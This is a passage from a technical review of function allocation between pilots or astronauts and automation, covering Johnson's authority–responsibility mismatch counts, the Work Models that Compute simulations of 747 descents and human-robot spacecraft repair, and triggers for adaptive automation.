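Johnson counts mismatches on paper by noting who has authority over each of the ten detailed functions and who is responsible for it. In the highly automated allocation, the computer has authority over the vertical profile, the waypoints and communication with controllers, but the pilot is responsible for all three. The pilot therefore has to confirm the target altitude, for example, and check which waypoint is active. The mostly automated allocation returns authority over communication to the pilot, which leaves two mismatches. The mixed allocation also returns authority over the vertical profile, which leaves one, and the mostly manual allocation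 has none.

These totals leave out heading, vertical speed and airspeed, which the autoflight system controls in all four allocations. Johnson assumes that the system is certified for these basic tasks and so can count as responsible for them. Without that assumption, each total rises by three, from 3, 2, 1 and 0 to 6, 5, 4 and 3. The ranking stays the same, but the mostly manual allocation is no longer free of mismatches, and designers would have to allow time for monitoring in that allocation too.

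The assumption is hard to defend as a statement about legal responsibility. Pritchett told a conference that a person can delegate authority to automation but not responsibility for a safe outcome, according to Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace* (2026). US aviation rules make the pilot in command responsible for the flight however much automation is in use. NASA's Lacher (2024) is less absolute in *Accountability for AI Enabled Systems Used in Critical Decision-making*, crediting today's automation with "limited authority and responsibility". That is still less than the full responsibility for three functions that Johnson's count assigns to it.

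Feigh and Pritchett offer a possible defence by making an exception for automation that has been proven safe in all foreseeable operating conditions. Ordinary certification does not cover all those conditions. They also note that many autoflight systems are not rated for unusual attitudes, such as an extreme bank, or for flight when ice may have formed on vital sensors.

The assumption makes more sense as a practical simplification, since a pilot can reasonably check a certified autopilot's heading less closely than a newly programmed route. But in Johnson's lists for the highly automated allocation, the pilot monitors heading, altitude and descent speed, which the mismatch measure leaves out. Evaluators would do better to report both sets of totals and state the assumption behind each.

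In *Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation*, Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya (2015) avoided this difficulty by assigning responsibility separately from authority, and only to flight crews and an air traffic controller. They divided eight groups of functions in five ways for authority and the same five ways for responsibility. Of the 25 combinations, 20 contained at least one mismatch, in which one party performed an action for which another was responsible. For each mismatch, their simulation automatically gave the responsible party a monitoring action.

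They found that the total demand on each party depended more on who was responsible than on who had authority. A designer who moves functions to the aircraft to relieve the controller may therefore achieve little if the controller remains responsible for them. The simulated parties checked every such action instantly and never made a mistake, so the result describes how much monitoring an allocation requires, and busy people would probably do less. Pritchett and Bhattacharyya (2016), in *Modeling the monitoring inherent within aviation function allocations*, recommend the same automatic detection for comparing large numbers of allocations and conditions.

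### Reading the measures together

Pritchett, Kim and Feigh warn that their measures can conflict, and the cockpit results worked out on paper already show this. The mostly automated allocation beats the mixed one on coherency but has one more mismatch. The mostly manual allocation does best on both measures but ties for the longest list of pilot actions. Combining the results into a single score would require deciding how many extra actions are worth one fewer mismatch, and the work model provides no basis for that decision. A single score would also hide the cause of a problem. A pilot who misses an altitude restriction may have been overloaded, interrupted, or relying on automation that had reached its limits, and each cause calls for a different design change.

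Johnson suggests that dynamic allocation might have a rigorous basis if evaluators could compare allocations during operation. None of the eight measures directly describes a change of allocation, but comparing the lists of pilot actions gives a rough description. If the pilot switches from the mostly automated allocation to the mostly manual one, 21 entries on the list stay the same, eight disappear and 13 are new. The pilot stops programming the computer and confirming its targets, and starts managing the waypoints and setting the heading, altitude and speed by hand.

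A designer could work out these figures for all 12 changes among the four allocations to see which alter the pilot's job most. But the figures are the same whether the change comes in level cruise or seconds before an altitude restriction. The designer has to simulate the work to find out whether the pilot could take on 13 new kinds of action in the time available.

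## Simulating an allocation: the cockpit study

Work Models that Compute (WMC) is a framework that turns a work model into a running simulation. A group at the Georgia Institute of Technology developed it to simulate one job under many allocations without rewriting the job each time. Johnson used WMC to simulate 360 descents into Los Angeles under the same four allocations as the paper analysis.

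### How the simulation runs a job

The model represents the environment as a set of resources, each holding one value, such as the current airspeed or the altitude to which the controller has cleared the aircraft. An action is a piece of work that one agent does at one moment, and it reads some resources and changes others. *A Simulation Engine to Predict Multi-Agent Work in Complex, Dynamic, Heterogeneous Systems*, by Pritchett, Christmann and Bigelow, describes agents as "responding to, and changing, their environment" by executing actions. The pilot and the automation affect each other only through resources. If the pilot dials in 200 knots, that action changes the target-speed resource, and the autothrottle reads the new value the next time it runs.

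Each action has a duration, a priority and a rule for working out when it must run next. Some actions run at fixed intervals, such as recalculating the aircraft's motion every 0.05 seconds. Other intervals depend on the situation. A pilot who is planning ahead checks progress towards a waypoint after a time equal to the remaining distance divided by the aircraft's maximum speed, so in still air the aircraft can't arrive before the next check. If that maximum were 350 knots, a pilot 10 nautical miles from the waypoint would check again after 103 seconds, and a pilot 2 miles away after 21 seconds.

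The simulation engine keeps all the actions in a list, ordered by when they are due. It runs the action at the top, calculates when that action is next due, puts it back in the list in order, and repeats. Suppose the pilot has to press the speed switch now, which takes one second, and the altitude-hold switch in 0.4 seconds. Meanwhile, the automation adjusts the flight controls about every 0.02 seconds. The engine runs the speed-switch action, then a series of control adjustments, then the altitude-hold action, at which point the pilot has two actions in progress.

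The basic simulated agent can perform any number of actions at once, which is reasonable for the automation. For the pilot, Johnson used a version with limited capacity. When a new action would take the pilot over the limit, the simulation compares priorities. The least important action waits if it has not begun, or stops if it has, and goes ahead once the pilot has capacity. For example, the pilot might break off the approach briefing when the aircraft meets the radio beam that leads to the runway.

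Special decision actions select between ways of doing the job. They read settings such as the phase of flight, the autopilot's mode and the current allocation, and assign the appropriate actions to the pilot or the automation. An evaluator can therefore switch to another allocation by changing a setting, without rewriting the description of the job.

Running the model also tests whether the description of an operation is complete and accurate, according to *Work models that compute to describe multiagent concepts of operation*. Readers of a written plan may not notice that it doesn't specify who enters a new altitude. A simulation would reveal the omission because the aircraft would not descend.

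### Dividing the control of airspeed

Johnson uses airspeed to show how an allocation creates teamwork. If the pilot controls the speed by hand, the model has one resource, the airspeed, and one action, which the pilot repeats every 2 seconds. If the automation takes over, it performs that action every 0.02 seconds, but it needs a speed to hold. The model therefore gains a second resource, the target airspeed, and a second action, in which the pilot updates the target every 60 seconds or after an instruction from a controller. An aircraft can fly without a target speed stored in a computer, so the target and the job of updating it exist only because the pilot and the automation share the work.

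The example also shows why evaluators should record how long actions take as well as how many there are, since automation can reduce the number of actions while increasing the total time they take. The pilot performs 30 speed-control actions a minute by hand, but only one with automation. In Johnson's illustration, each manual correction takes 0.01 seconds and each target update takes 2 seconds, so the pilot's time on the task rises from 0.3 seconds a minute by hand to 2 seconds with automation. These durations are not measurements, and 0.01 seconds is far too short for a human movement.

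### Four allocations and 360 flights

Each simulated Boeing 747-400 flight started at 31,000 feet, about 30 nautical miles before the planned start of the descent, and ended on the final approach at 150 feet above sea level. A flight took about 28 minutes in normal conditions. The table shows how the four allocations divided the work.

| Work | Highly automated | Mostly automated | Mixed | Mostly manual |
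|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving controllers' instructions | Computer, with the pilot confirming | Pilot | Pilot | Pilot |
| Setting targets for heading | Computer | Computer | Computer | Pilot |
| Setting targets for altitude and speed | Computer | Computer | Pilot | Pilot |

Johnson ran each allocation in ten scenario variants. One was a normal descent with no wind and every clearance on time. In three, the clearance to descend came about 130, 150 or 200 seconds after the planned start of the descent, but the altitude restrictions ahead still applied. In another three, the controller unexpectedly sent the aircraft straight to a later waypoint. The last three had an unexpected tailwind of 30, 50 or 80 knots during part of the descent.

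The simulated pilot was opportunistic, tactical or strategic for the whole flight. Johnson calls these cognitive control modes, and they differ in how far ahead the pilot thinks. An opportunistic pilot monitored only altitude and descent speed, while a tactical one made most of the checks in the model. A strategic pilot made every check and timed them for when something was likely to happen. If the clearance to descend was late, the strategic pilot also slowed the aircraft in advance to make it easier to bring down.

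Johnson also varied how many actions the pilot could handle at once, with limits of 3, 7 and 50, the last in effect unlimited. Each allocation ran once with every combination of the ten variants, three modes and three limits, for 90 flights per allocation and 360 in all.

### How much the pilot had to do

The table gives averages per flight for several of Johnson's measures. A difference is statistically significant if it is large compared with the spread of results within each group.

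| Measure | Highly automated | Mostly automated | Mixed | Mostly manual | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot actions, unlimited capacity | 543 | 544 | 902 | 773 | Both automated allocations lower than mixed |
| Interruptions, all flights | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.99 | 1.03 | No test reported |
| Seconds too far from the commanded speed, unlimited capacity | 146 | 147 | 161 | 157 | Both automated allocations lower than the other two |
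| Seconds more than 400 feet off the path, late clearance | 621 | 650 | 435 | 435 | Both automated allocations higher than the other two |
| Seconds when the required descent rate exceeded the limit, unlimited capacity | 172 | 177 | 109 | 74 | Mostly manual lower than both automated allocations; mixed lower than mostly automated |

The pilot had the most to do in the mixed allocation, which combined setting targets by hand, as in the mostly manual allocation, with monitoring the computer's route, as in the mostly automated one. Partial automation therefore increased the pilot's work instead of reducing it.

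The combined duration of the pilot's actions differed significantly only between the highly automated allocation (1,607 seconds) and the mixed one (2,396 seconds). The flight lasted about 1,660 seconds, so the pilot had an average of about one action in progress at any moment under the highly automated allocation and 1.4 under the mixed one.

Johnson concludes that automation changed the nature of the pilot's workload but did not reduce the total, since the total did not differ significantly between the most and least automated allocations. The first claim is true of the simulation, where monitoring dominated the pilot's work in the two automated allocations, while the other two also required substantial direct flying and interaction with the automation.

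The second part goes too far. The pilot performed 30% fewer actions in the highly automated allocation than in the mostly manual one. This difference was not statistically significant, but that does not show that the totals were equal, especially when results varied so much within each allocation. The standard deviations were 327 actions for the highly automated allocation and 577 for the mostly manual one. The pilots who said in a survey that automation had not reduced their workload may have been right, but these flights can't confirm it.

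When capacity was limited, the simulated pilot mostly gave up monitoring, because Johnson had given most monitoring a lower priority than other work. With room for only three actions, the pilot in the mixed and mostly manual allocations also put off some of the flying and some interactions with the automation. In the two automated allocations, the pilot mainly dropped monitoring, including the checks needed because the pilot was responsible for work the computer was doing. An opportunistic pilot never made those checks, even with unlimited capacity. An allocation can therefore seem manageable, with all the urgent work done on time, while nobody is checking the automation, a situation similar to that of the crew at Cali.

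Johnson predicted that an unexpected change of route would cause a spike in work in the three allocations where the computer manages the route, because the pilot would have to reprogram the computer. The extra work was small, and the new route had fewer waypoints, which removed other tasks. None of the abnormal scenarios raised the pilot's total taskload. This is hard to believe of a real cockpit, and Johnson notes that the model did not include every way a pilot might respond to such events.

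### Interruptions

The averages correspond to about 16 interruptions of a checklist or briefing in 90 flights for the highly automated allocation, 20 for the mostly automated one, 89 for the mixed one and 93 for the mostly manual one.

The pilot had about five times as many interruptions with less automation, probably because the automated allocations held the speed more closely. Looser control of the speed triggers the "DRAG REQUIRED" message more often.

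Johnson reports no significance test for interruptions and gives standard deviations of 0.04 for the two automated allocations and 0.09 for the other two. These figures must be mislabelled, because interruptions are counted in whole numbers, and any set of whole numbers with an average of 0.18 has a standard deviation of at least 0.38. The published figures are about the right size for standard errors, which measure the uncertainty in an average and, for 90 flights, are roughly a tenth of the standard deviation. The gap between the allocations is still wide, but the number of interruptions varied much more from flight to flight than the published figures show.

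The pilot's capacity had a smaller effect. A pilot with little capacity kept putting the checklists aside for more urgent work and took longer to finish them, so an alert was more likely to arrive during a checklist.

### Late clearances and tailwinds

Averaged over the scenarios, the allocation made no significant difference to how long the aircraft spent more than 400 feet off its planned path. (Johnson left out the rerouted flights, in which the planned path no longer applied.) But in two scenarios it had large, significant effects, in opposite directions. When the clearance came late, the aircraft spent about 200 seconds longer off the path if the computer managed the descent than if the pilot did. In a tailwind, the computer kept the aircraft on the path better than the pilot did.

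The number of air traffic restrictions the aircraft broke followed the same pattern, though Johnson reports no test of the differences between allocations on that measure. The allocation had no clear effect on engine thrust or the time to land.

A late clearance requires the pilot or the computer to work out one steep descent and begin it quickly. In the mixed and mostly manual allocations, the pilot could command any descent rate the aircraft could achieve. In the other two, the computer kept to a lower, preprogrammed maximum. Pilots can override this limit, but Johnson assumed that the simulated pilot would not notice it.

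A tailwind requires frequent small corrections, which the computer made continually. When pilots managed the descent, a strategic pilot checked the path every 15 seconds, or every 2 seconds once the aircraft was more than 50 feet off it. A tactical pilot checked every 60 seconds, and an opportunistic pilot did not correct the vertical path.

The pilot's mode also mattered when the clearance was late. In the two automated allocations, the strategic pilot broke significantly fewer restrictions than the other two. This pilot had slowed down in advance, which partly made up for an allocation that did not suit the situation.

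In a tailwind with the mostly manual allocation, the strategic pilot broke more restrictions than the less careful pilots, which looks like a flaw in the model. Johnson suggests that the wind brought the aircraft to its cleared altitude early, where it levelled off until the next instruction. By then, the aircraft was too close to the next waypoint to descend in time. The simulated controller was a script that issued clearances at fixed times. A real pilot could have asked for a lower altitude, and a real controller could have anticipated the problem.

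The figures for the required descent rate also cannot be compared directly across the four allocations. Johnson measured the rate against the computer's programmed limit in the two automated allocations, but against the aircraft's own, higher limit in the other two. The automated allocations would therefore have looked worse even if the aircraft had followed the same path in all four. In the automated allocations, the required rate exceeded the programmed limit even in the normal descent.

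### Switching between allocations

These opposite results are a good argument for dynamic allocation. The crew could leave the descent to the computer in a changing wind and take over the vertical path when a clearance comes late.

Switching from the mostly automated allocation to either the mostly manual or the mixed one after a late clearance would cut the time spent off the path by about 214 seconds. With the mixed allocation, the computer would keep managing the route, so the pilot would have less to take over, but this allocation also gave the pilot the most to do. A test with operators could compare the two changes directly.

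The title of Johnson's report refers to a methodology for dynamic function allocation, but each of the 360 flights kept one allocation from beginning to end. In the mixed and mostly manual flights, the pilot was already managing the vertical path when the late clearance came, and did not have to take it over from the computer. Switching would therefore save the full 214 seconds only if a pilot could instantly and without a mistake notice the problem, decide to switch, find out what the aircraft was doing and start the descent.

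The flights also leave most of the switching rule undetermined. Johnson tried three delays, all long enough to cause trouble, so the results do not show how late a clearance must be before switching is worthwhile. None of the flights combined a late clearance with a tailwind, the one case in which the two findings would conflict about what the crew should do.

Johnson leaves all this to future work and suggests simulating several schemes. One is adaptable automation with a "playbook" of prepared allocations for the pilot to choose from. Another is adaptive automation that responds to the situation and the pilot's state. Johnson also proposes calculating the measures during flight, so that the automation could detect when another allocation would score better. The automation would then have to resolve the same conflicts between measures as a designer does, in much less time.

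WMC can already reassign actions, since its decision actions can read which allocation is in force. The evaluator would have to add the work of the handover, including which displays the pilot reads, how long that takes and who finishes a half-done task. Otherwise, a simulated switch would take no time or effort, and frequent switching would look better than it is.

### Assumptions about the pilot

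The model of the autoflight system came from earlier studies that had validated it with people in a simulator, but no such evidence supported the simulated pilot's behaviour. Johnson's team decided what a pilot in each mode would monitor, how often, and what an overloaded pilot would give up.

Some of the results follow from these decisions. Strategic pilots monitored more because Johnson defined them that way. The advantage of the less automated allocations after a late clearance depends partly on the assumption that pilots overlook the computer's limit. If most airline pilots know about the limit and override it, much of that advantage could disappear, along with much of the case for switching.

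The simulated pilot also had a perfect memory, so after an interruption it always went back to the checklist and finished it correctly. Real pilots sometimes skip a step or drop the rest of the checklist, according to research that Johnson cites. Forgetting would probably matter most in the mixed and mostly manual allocations, where interruptions were most common, so the simulation may overstate how well those allocations work.

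The modeller has to write the pilot's response in advance, so an event can surprise the simulated pilot only by its timing. Johnson acknowledges that this also made entirely unpredicted circumstances hard to model. Those are the circumstances in which a person is most likely to have to take over from the automation.

The significance tests don't make up for these gaps. In an ordinary experiment, results vary within each group because of chance and differences between people, and researchers use the test to judge whether chance could explain the difference between groups. In Johnson's study, the variation came mainly from running each allocation with different modes and scenarios that the team had chosen. The p-value for the number of pilot actions was 0.010, which would normally mean that chance alone would produce differences at least this large in about 1% of experiments. That interpretation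 doesn't apply here because the study had no random sample of pilots or flights. The team could have lowered the p-value by adding more wind speeds, without learning anything new about pilots.

The tests also did not use the fact that all four allocations went through exactly the same conditions, which meant Johnson could have compared them flight by flight. For the 30 conditions with unlimited capacity, Johnson could have reported how often one allocation required fewer actions than another. That count would have been more informative than the p-value, and it would not have implied anything about a wider population.

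Johnson considered the measures validated if they detected known problems with function allocation, and most did. This is a useful check that the measures respond to the model as intended, but weak evidence about real cockpits, because the team knew about these problems when they built the model. Johnson recommended comparing the results with human-in-the-loop tests or real operations.

### Later checks of the method

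No published study appears to have put real pilots through the same four allocations and compared their behaviour with the simulation. Later checks of WMC concern other jobs.

Starr, Lightsey and Feigh (2025), in *Work Models that Compute*, applied it to Lunar Flashlight, a small NASA spacecraft whose thrusters became unreliable because of debris in the fuel lines. Ground operators learned to steer the spacecraft by rotating it and firing one thruster at the right point in each turn. In what they call a preliminary study, Starr and colleagues simulated the operators' work and compared the simulation with flight data.

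The team had used its software for commanding these manoeuvres in real time only twice before the thrusters failed completely, so there is little to compare the simulation with. The study also simulates a second allocation, never flown, in which the spacecraft does the work itself. Designers will often be in this position, because they want to use a simulation to judge a new allocation but can check it only against the one they already have.

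A simulation can be useful with less validation if designers use it only to find problems. CSEL, a laboratory at Ohio State University, describes WMC as a "discovery tool" in a case study on handling contingencies in urban air mobility, a planned form of short-range air transport. Simulating the procedures can reveal where a design needs clearer specifications, which designers can then write even if they don't trust the simulation's timings.

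*An experimental refinement of computational models of human-robot teams* (Ma, Ye and colleagues, 2020) provides the most direct comparison with people, who worked with a robot on a spaceflight task. The results confirmed the simulation's predictions about the relative effects of different allocations, which supports using WMC to compare allocations, at least for that task. The experiment also showed that the model needed to include the time people spend communicating and moving from one action to the next. Leaving out this time may do little harm when a simulation compares two fixed allocations, if the omitted time is about the same for both. It matters much more when simulating a switch between allocations, because a handover consists mostly of communicating and changing tasks.

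## Simulating teams of people and robots

As a team grows, its members spend more time communicating and changing tasks. An astronaut repairing a spacecraft with several robots may have to steer an arm, wait for a tool and check another robot's work, so coordinating the team can take as much effort as the repair. In 2019 Martijn IJtsma, Lanssie Ma, Amy Pritchett and Karen Feigh published a three-phase method for comparing designs for such teams. The designer analyses how the actions in a job depend on each other, simulates candidate allocations in WMC, and compares the results. The National Academies report lists the method among promising responses to a shortage of methods for studying in detail how people and machines interact.

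### Finding allocations in the structure of the work

The designer starts from an abstraction hierarchy and breaks the work into actions, each performed by one agent in one period of time. For each action, the designer records what information it needs and produces, which tools and parts it uses, and where it takes place. These entries show how the actions are linked. For example, replacing a panel has to follow the inspection that found it broken, and the two actions share a location and the inspection result.

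In a network diagram of these links, closely connected actions form clusters. If one agent performs a whole cluster, the team needs fewer messages, tool handovers or trips, so each cluster suggests a candidate allocation. But different kinds of link can suggest different divisions. In the group's example of spacecraft maintenance, no two of the main functions used the same tools or parts, so dividing the work by function looked sensible. Information still passed between functions, because whoever repairs a component has to know what the inspection found. A designer who wants the shortest mission may split the clusters so that several agents can work at once.

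The designer also decides who is responsible for each action. The group assumed that a robot cannot be held responsible for an outcome, so a person has to check everything a robot does. This creates the same kind of mismatch between authority and responsibility as in the cockpit, but here the designer also chooses how the person checks the robot's work.

### Interaction modes

An interaction mode is a way for a person to direct a robot or check its work. In teleoperation, the person steers the robot throughout an action. In command sequencing, the person sends instructions beforehand and the robot carries them out. The person can check the work by monitoring the robot live or by confirming the result afterwards. The designer can choose whether the robot must wait for that confirmation before starting its next action.

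These modes take up very different amounts of a person's time. Suppose a robot needs ten minutes to fit a part. An astronaut who teleoperates or monitors it is busy for all ten. An astronaut who only sends commands and checks the result has eight minutes for other work if each step takes one minute. Distance can also limit the choice of mode. With a communication delay of 10 seconds, a controller on Earth cannot react quickly enough to steer the robot or stop it, and can only send commands and confirm results.

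During a run, WMC adds the person's part of each action automatically. A teleoperated robot cannot begin until its operator is free, and both stay busy until the action ends. The software also adds trips between work sites and trips to fetch tools. One late action can therefore hold up agents that had no part in it.

### Repairing a spacecraft in orbit

The group's example concerns missions far from Earth, where communication delays would leave astronauts with less help from the ground. The team has to inspect a panel, a filter and some wiring on the outside of a spacecraft, and repair or replace any faulty parts. One astronaut works outside and another inside, with a humanoid robot, a large robotic arm and a free-flying robot. Mission control supports them with a 10-second delay.

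The outside astronaut is responsible for the arm, and normally teleoperates it while monitoring its work. The inside astronaut is responsible for the humanoid, which works from commands, and can monitor it live. Mission control commands the free-flying robot and confirms each of its actions. The group simulated three allocations and reran one with a different interaction mode for the arm.

| Allocation | Division of the work | Interaction with the arm | Mission time |
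|---|---|---|---|
| By function | Outside astronaut inspects everything, arm replaces the panel, humanoid replaces the filter, free-flying robot repairs the wiring | Teleoperation and live monitoring | 86 minutes |
| By function, arm commanded | The same | Commands, then confirmation | 63 minutes |
| By shared resources | One agent does all the work with a given set of tools, and whoever inspects a component helps to repair it | Teleoperation and live monitoring | 81 minutes |
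| Parallel | Two or three agents share each function so that they can work at once | Teleoperation and live monitoring | 71 minutes |

The two versions of the function-based allocation divide the tasks identically, yet commanding the arm shortened the mission by 23 minutes, or 27%. With teleoperation, the outside astronaut had to steer and watch the arm while it replaced the panel. The remaining inspections had to wait, and the other agents stood idle. Commanding the arm left the astronaut free to continue inspecting, and it also reduced the exchange of information by 13%. (The published explanation of the delay refers to the humanoid, but in this allocation it is the arm that replaces the panel.)

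This change of mode saved more time than any change in the division of work. The parallel allocation was only 15 minutes faster than the teleoperated function-based one. The group calls the parallel allocation the fastest, but it was fastest only among the runs in which the astronaut teleoperated the arm. They did not test it with a commanded arm, although in the parallel allocation too the astronaut had to postpone other tasks to operate the arm.

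The parallel allocation had the least idle time of the three, but its agents exchanged the most information and handed over the most tools and parts. They also made the most trips, partly because the humanoid kept moving between sites. The allocation by shared resources had slightly less idle time than the teleoperated function-based one and needed the least monitoring and control. The group had designed it to reduce communication, but the function-based allocation needed fewer exchanges of information.

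The total number of actions was similar in all the runs, so comparing taskload alone would have shown little difference between missions of 63 and 86 minutes. A static work analysis can show that the outside astronaut both inspects components and operates the arm, but the simulation also shows how long these tasks overlap and who has to wait as a result. Mission time does not fully measure teamwork either. *Metrics for Human-Robot Team Design* (2022) proposes five measures of teamwork, which in another comparison of spacecraft maintenance teams detected aspects of the interaction that measures of performance and efficiency had missed.

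### What the simulation assumes about the team

The simplest simulated agent starts each action as soon as it can, takes the expected time and makes no mistakes. The modeller can limit an agent's capacity, as in the cockpit study, or script a fault, but otherwise the simulated people and robots are equally reliable.

This favours the commanded arm. Live monitoring is valuable because the astronaut can stop a mistake before it does damage. If the arm never makes one, monitoring only takes up time, so a check afterwards will look better. The commanded version also requires an arm that can carry out a sequence by itself, but the group had chosen manual operation to reflect the current state of space robotics. The 23 minutes are therefore what the team would save if nothing went wrong.

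*Modelling and evaluating failures in human-robot teaming using simulation* (Ma, Ijtsma and colleagues, 2018) had already extended WMC to study robot failures in different teams during spacewalks. Simulating the same arm fault in both versions of the function-based allocation would show how much of the saving remains.

The communication results also look incomplete. In the parallel allocation, mission control sent information to other agents but never received any, even though it was supposed to confirm everything the free-flying robot did. The simulated confirmations probably took up time without using any information from the robot. Real controllers would need pictures or readings, which would increase communication.

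Each mission time also depends on the expected durations in the model. The five-minute difference between the teleoperated function-based allocation and the shared-resources allocation could easily disappear if some durations were wrong. The effect of commanding the arm is more credible because the timeline shows what caused it. The group estimates that WMC could test several thousand team designs in a couple of seconds, so an evaluator could vary the durations and see which rankings stay the same.

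### Teams that can change strategy

Dynamic allocation is useful only if the team has more than one workable way to do the job. IJtsma (2019) argues in *Computational simulation of adaptation of work strategies in human-robot teams* that designers should plan for multiple strategies from the start. A strategy here includes the order and timing of the work as well as who does it. The thesis presents a method for identifying and simulating feasible strategies, and uses two space operations to show how an allocation or an interaction mode can leave a team with fewer options. In *Simulating Human-Robot Teamwork Dynamics for Evaluation of Work Strategies in Human-Robot Teams*, IJtsma, Ye and colleagues (2019) compared two strategies for an astronaut working with a rover.

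IJtsma and Hargis (2025) present the latest extension, a toolkit, in *A Graph-Based Conceptual Modeling Framework to Design for Human–Robot Coordination*. In their example, a ground robot with a remote operator crosses earthquake debris at a nuclear power plant. The robot drives and the operator points its camera. Either can plan the path, locate obstacles or assess the robot's position, so these three shared functions can be allocated in eight ways.

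They scored these allocations by modularity, which compares the number of links inside each agent's role with the number expected by chance. A high score means that each agent's functions depend mostly on each other, so the two agents should need less coordination. The best score was 0.082, when the operator either took all three shared functions or left only path planning to the robot. The worst was −0.163, when the operator planned the path and the robot did the other two.

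This complicates writing a switching rule, because an operator who sees the robot heading towards a blocked passage might well take over only path planning, which would produce the allocation with the worst score. However, the score predicts coordination from the pattern of links alone and does not measure the operator's workload.

To study timing, IJtsma and Hargis varied how far ahead the team looked for obstacles and planned, from 2.5 to 20 metres. They also varied how old the planned path could get before someone had to update it, from 0 to 70 seconds. For example, if the limit was 20 seconds and the path was 25 seconds old, the simulation updated the path before choosing the next waypoint. Sometimes it had to update the map of obstacles first. Nine distances and 15 time limits gave 135 runs.

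When the team looked farther ahead, it could safely use an older path, so the operator and the robot exchanged information less often. For each distance, the robot drove into unsafe areas if communication fell below a minimum. In one run with a shorter view ahead, relaxing the limit beyond 35 seconds would have let this happen. Communicating more than the minimum gave the operator more work with little benefit. If dust reduced visibility, a designer could use this minimum to estimate how often the team would have to replan and whether the operator could keep up.

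But both settings stayed the same throughout each run, and the two researchers note that real operators adjust them as conditions change. Their simulated agents also performed every function instantly and perfectly, so handing over path planning would take no time, however often it happened. None of the group's published simulations appears to measure the time or performance lost by changing the allocation partway through a job.

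IJtsma and Hargis deliberately made the agents perfect, arguing that a strategy that is difficult for perfect agents will certainly be difficult in reality. This gives good reason to be suspicious of a strategy that fails in simulation, although real teams sometimes find workarounds that the modeller did not include. But success in simulation is not a reason to trust a strategy, since slow responses or mistakes could still make it fail in practice.

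*A Computational Framework for Optimal Adaptive Function Allocation* comes closer to simulating a dynamic scheme. It proposes simulating every possible allocation for a team, then using optimisation to choose among them according to the physical conditions, the available information and the person's mental workload. The measures include task performance, workload and coherency. As with switching in the cockpit simulation, the result is realistic only if the measures also include the time and effort each change takes.

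### Comparisons with real teams

In the experiment by Ma and colleagues that confirmed the simulation's predictions about relative effects, some participants worked with a robot that could only inspect, and others with one that could also fetch. Participants rated the fetching robot as a significantly better teammate, even when it made the whole job slower and left them with less to do. The robot's idle time and the time when person and robot were both working predicted well how participants saw the robot. Participants with more idle time did not always perceive a lower workload.

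A designer therefore cannot use simulated idle time to measure how hard people will find the work, and people may not prefer the fastest allocation. The experiment also does not test the main finding of the maintenance case, that one busy astronaut can delay several other agents.

The Lunar Flashlight study provides less evidence about teamwork than its use of flight data suggests. In the simulation, the spacecraft fired its thruster at normal strength for two minutes under ground control and for more than six when it controlled itself. But Starr and colleagues left out commanding, monitoring, confirming and direct control, although the real operators did all four, so the simulated ground team appears to do no work. Adding these actions would probably slow the ground-controlled version further, so the spacecraft would still perform better when it controlled itself, but by a different margin.

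The flight data could not reveal this omission. Thrust was almost negligible both times operators used the real-time software, so Starr and colleagues relied mainly on another burn, in which the spacecraft followed commands written in advance. Comparing the simulation with that burn tests the model of the spacecraft's motion but hardly tests the model of the people. Starr and colleagues also found that one simulated action, updating the thrust estimate, stood for seven separate interactions in the real operation. They now advise against using WMC to reproduce a known system in detail and recommend it for exploring new ones.

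In a project at Ohio State University, IJtsma plans to develop ways of adjusting coordination costs during operation, and to validate the work in disaster response and space operations. IJtsma and Hargis suggest controlled studies of designers working with and without the toolkit. Such studies could show whether it leads to better designs, but measuring the burden of changing an allocation would require real operators to change one.

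## Testing changes of control with human operators

In a human-in-the-loop test, people operate the system or a simulator of it. Such a test can measure how gaining or losing a function partway through a job affects the operator, which the simulations left out. Researchers have run dozens of these experiments, mostly with students flying simplified aircraft or supervising simulated drones. The results depend on the switching rule and on what the researchers compared it with, so an evaluator has to choose both before recruiting participants.

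### The trigger

Every switching rule has a trigger, the condition that starts a change of allocation. Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012) grouped triggers by source: the operator, the system, the environment, the task or mission, and the time or place. The table gives five common triggers, each with an invented rule for the descent.

| Trigger | Possible rule for the descent | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
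| Elapsed time | The pilot sets the altitude targets for five minutes in every 20. | The change may come when the pilot is busiest. |
| Critical event | The pilot takes over the altitude targets when a clearance is late. | It takes no account of how well the pilot is coping, and designers may not have listed the event that matters. |
| Falling performance | The computer takes over the altitude targets when the pilot strays from the path. | The problem has already begun, and the pilot may have left the path on purpose. |
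| Physiological signal | The computer takes over when the pilot's heart rate or brain activity suggests overload. | Speech, emotion and the surroundings affect the signal too, and people differ. |
| Predictive model | The computer takes over when a model forecasts overload. | The forecast may be wrong for this pilot or this situation. |

Critical events are the easiest triggers to test, because an evaluator can stage them. A performance trigger responds to how the operator is actually doing, but designers need a great deal of data to know what normal performance looks like, and they have to combine performance on several tasks into one score. *Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes an experiment that compared two such scores for people supervising drones. One counted all tasks equally, and the other weighted them by priority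 and frequency. Performance and workload did not differ significantly, but participants found changes of control less disruptive with the weighted score.

Physiological signals are available even when the operator is only watching, but they measure workload imperfectly. Miller, Peterson and colleagues (2014), in *Workload-Adaptive Human Interface to Aid Robust Decision Making in Human-System Interface*, recorded the heart activity of 13 people during simulated flight tasks. A model that combined heart measures with response times explained 55% of the variation in how hard people said they were working. A trigger based on this model would sometimes relieve people who felt fine and miss others who were struggling. The team planned to forecast workload from the upcoming tasks and then correct the forecast with physiological data, so that neither source had to be accurate on its own.

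### Switching back and forth

Suppose the computer takes over the altitude targets whenever the aircraft is more than 200 feet off its path, and returns them to the pilot as soon as the error falls below 200 feet. If the error kept crossing that limit, the pilot would lose and regain the task every few seconds. O'Hara and Higgins warn that such rapid switching could distract operators and disrupt their work, and that physiological triggers are especially prone to it because the signals rise and fall quickly.

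*Adaptive function allocation stabilization* (2013) reports that a heart-rate trigger caused many more reallocations than a performance trigger, and that the level of automation did not settle during a 30-minute session. The article takes this continued change in level as a sign that adaptive allocation stays relevant over longer periods, since people kept needing different amounts of help. But a badly tuned rule that keeps overshooting would produce the same pattern, so the number of changes alone cannot show which explanation is right.

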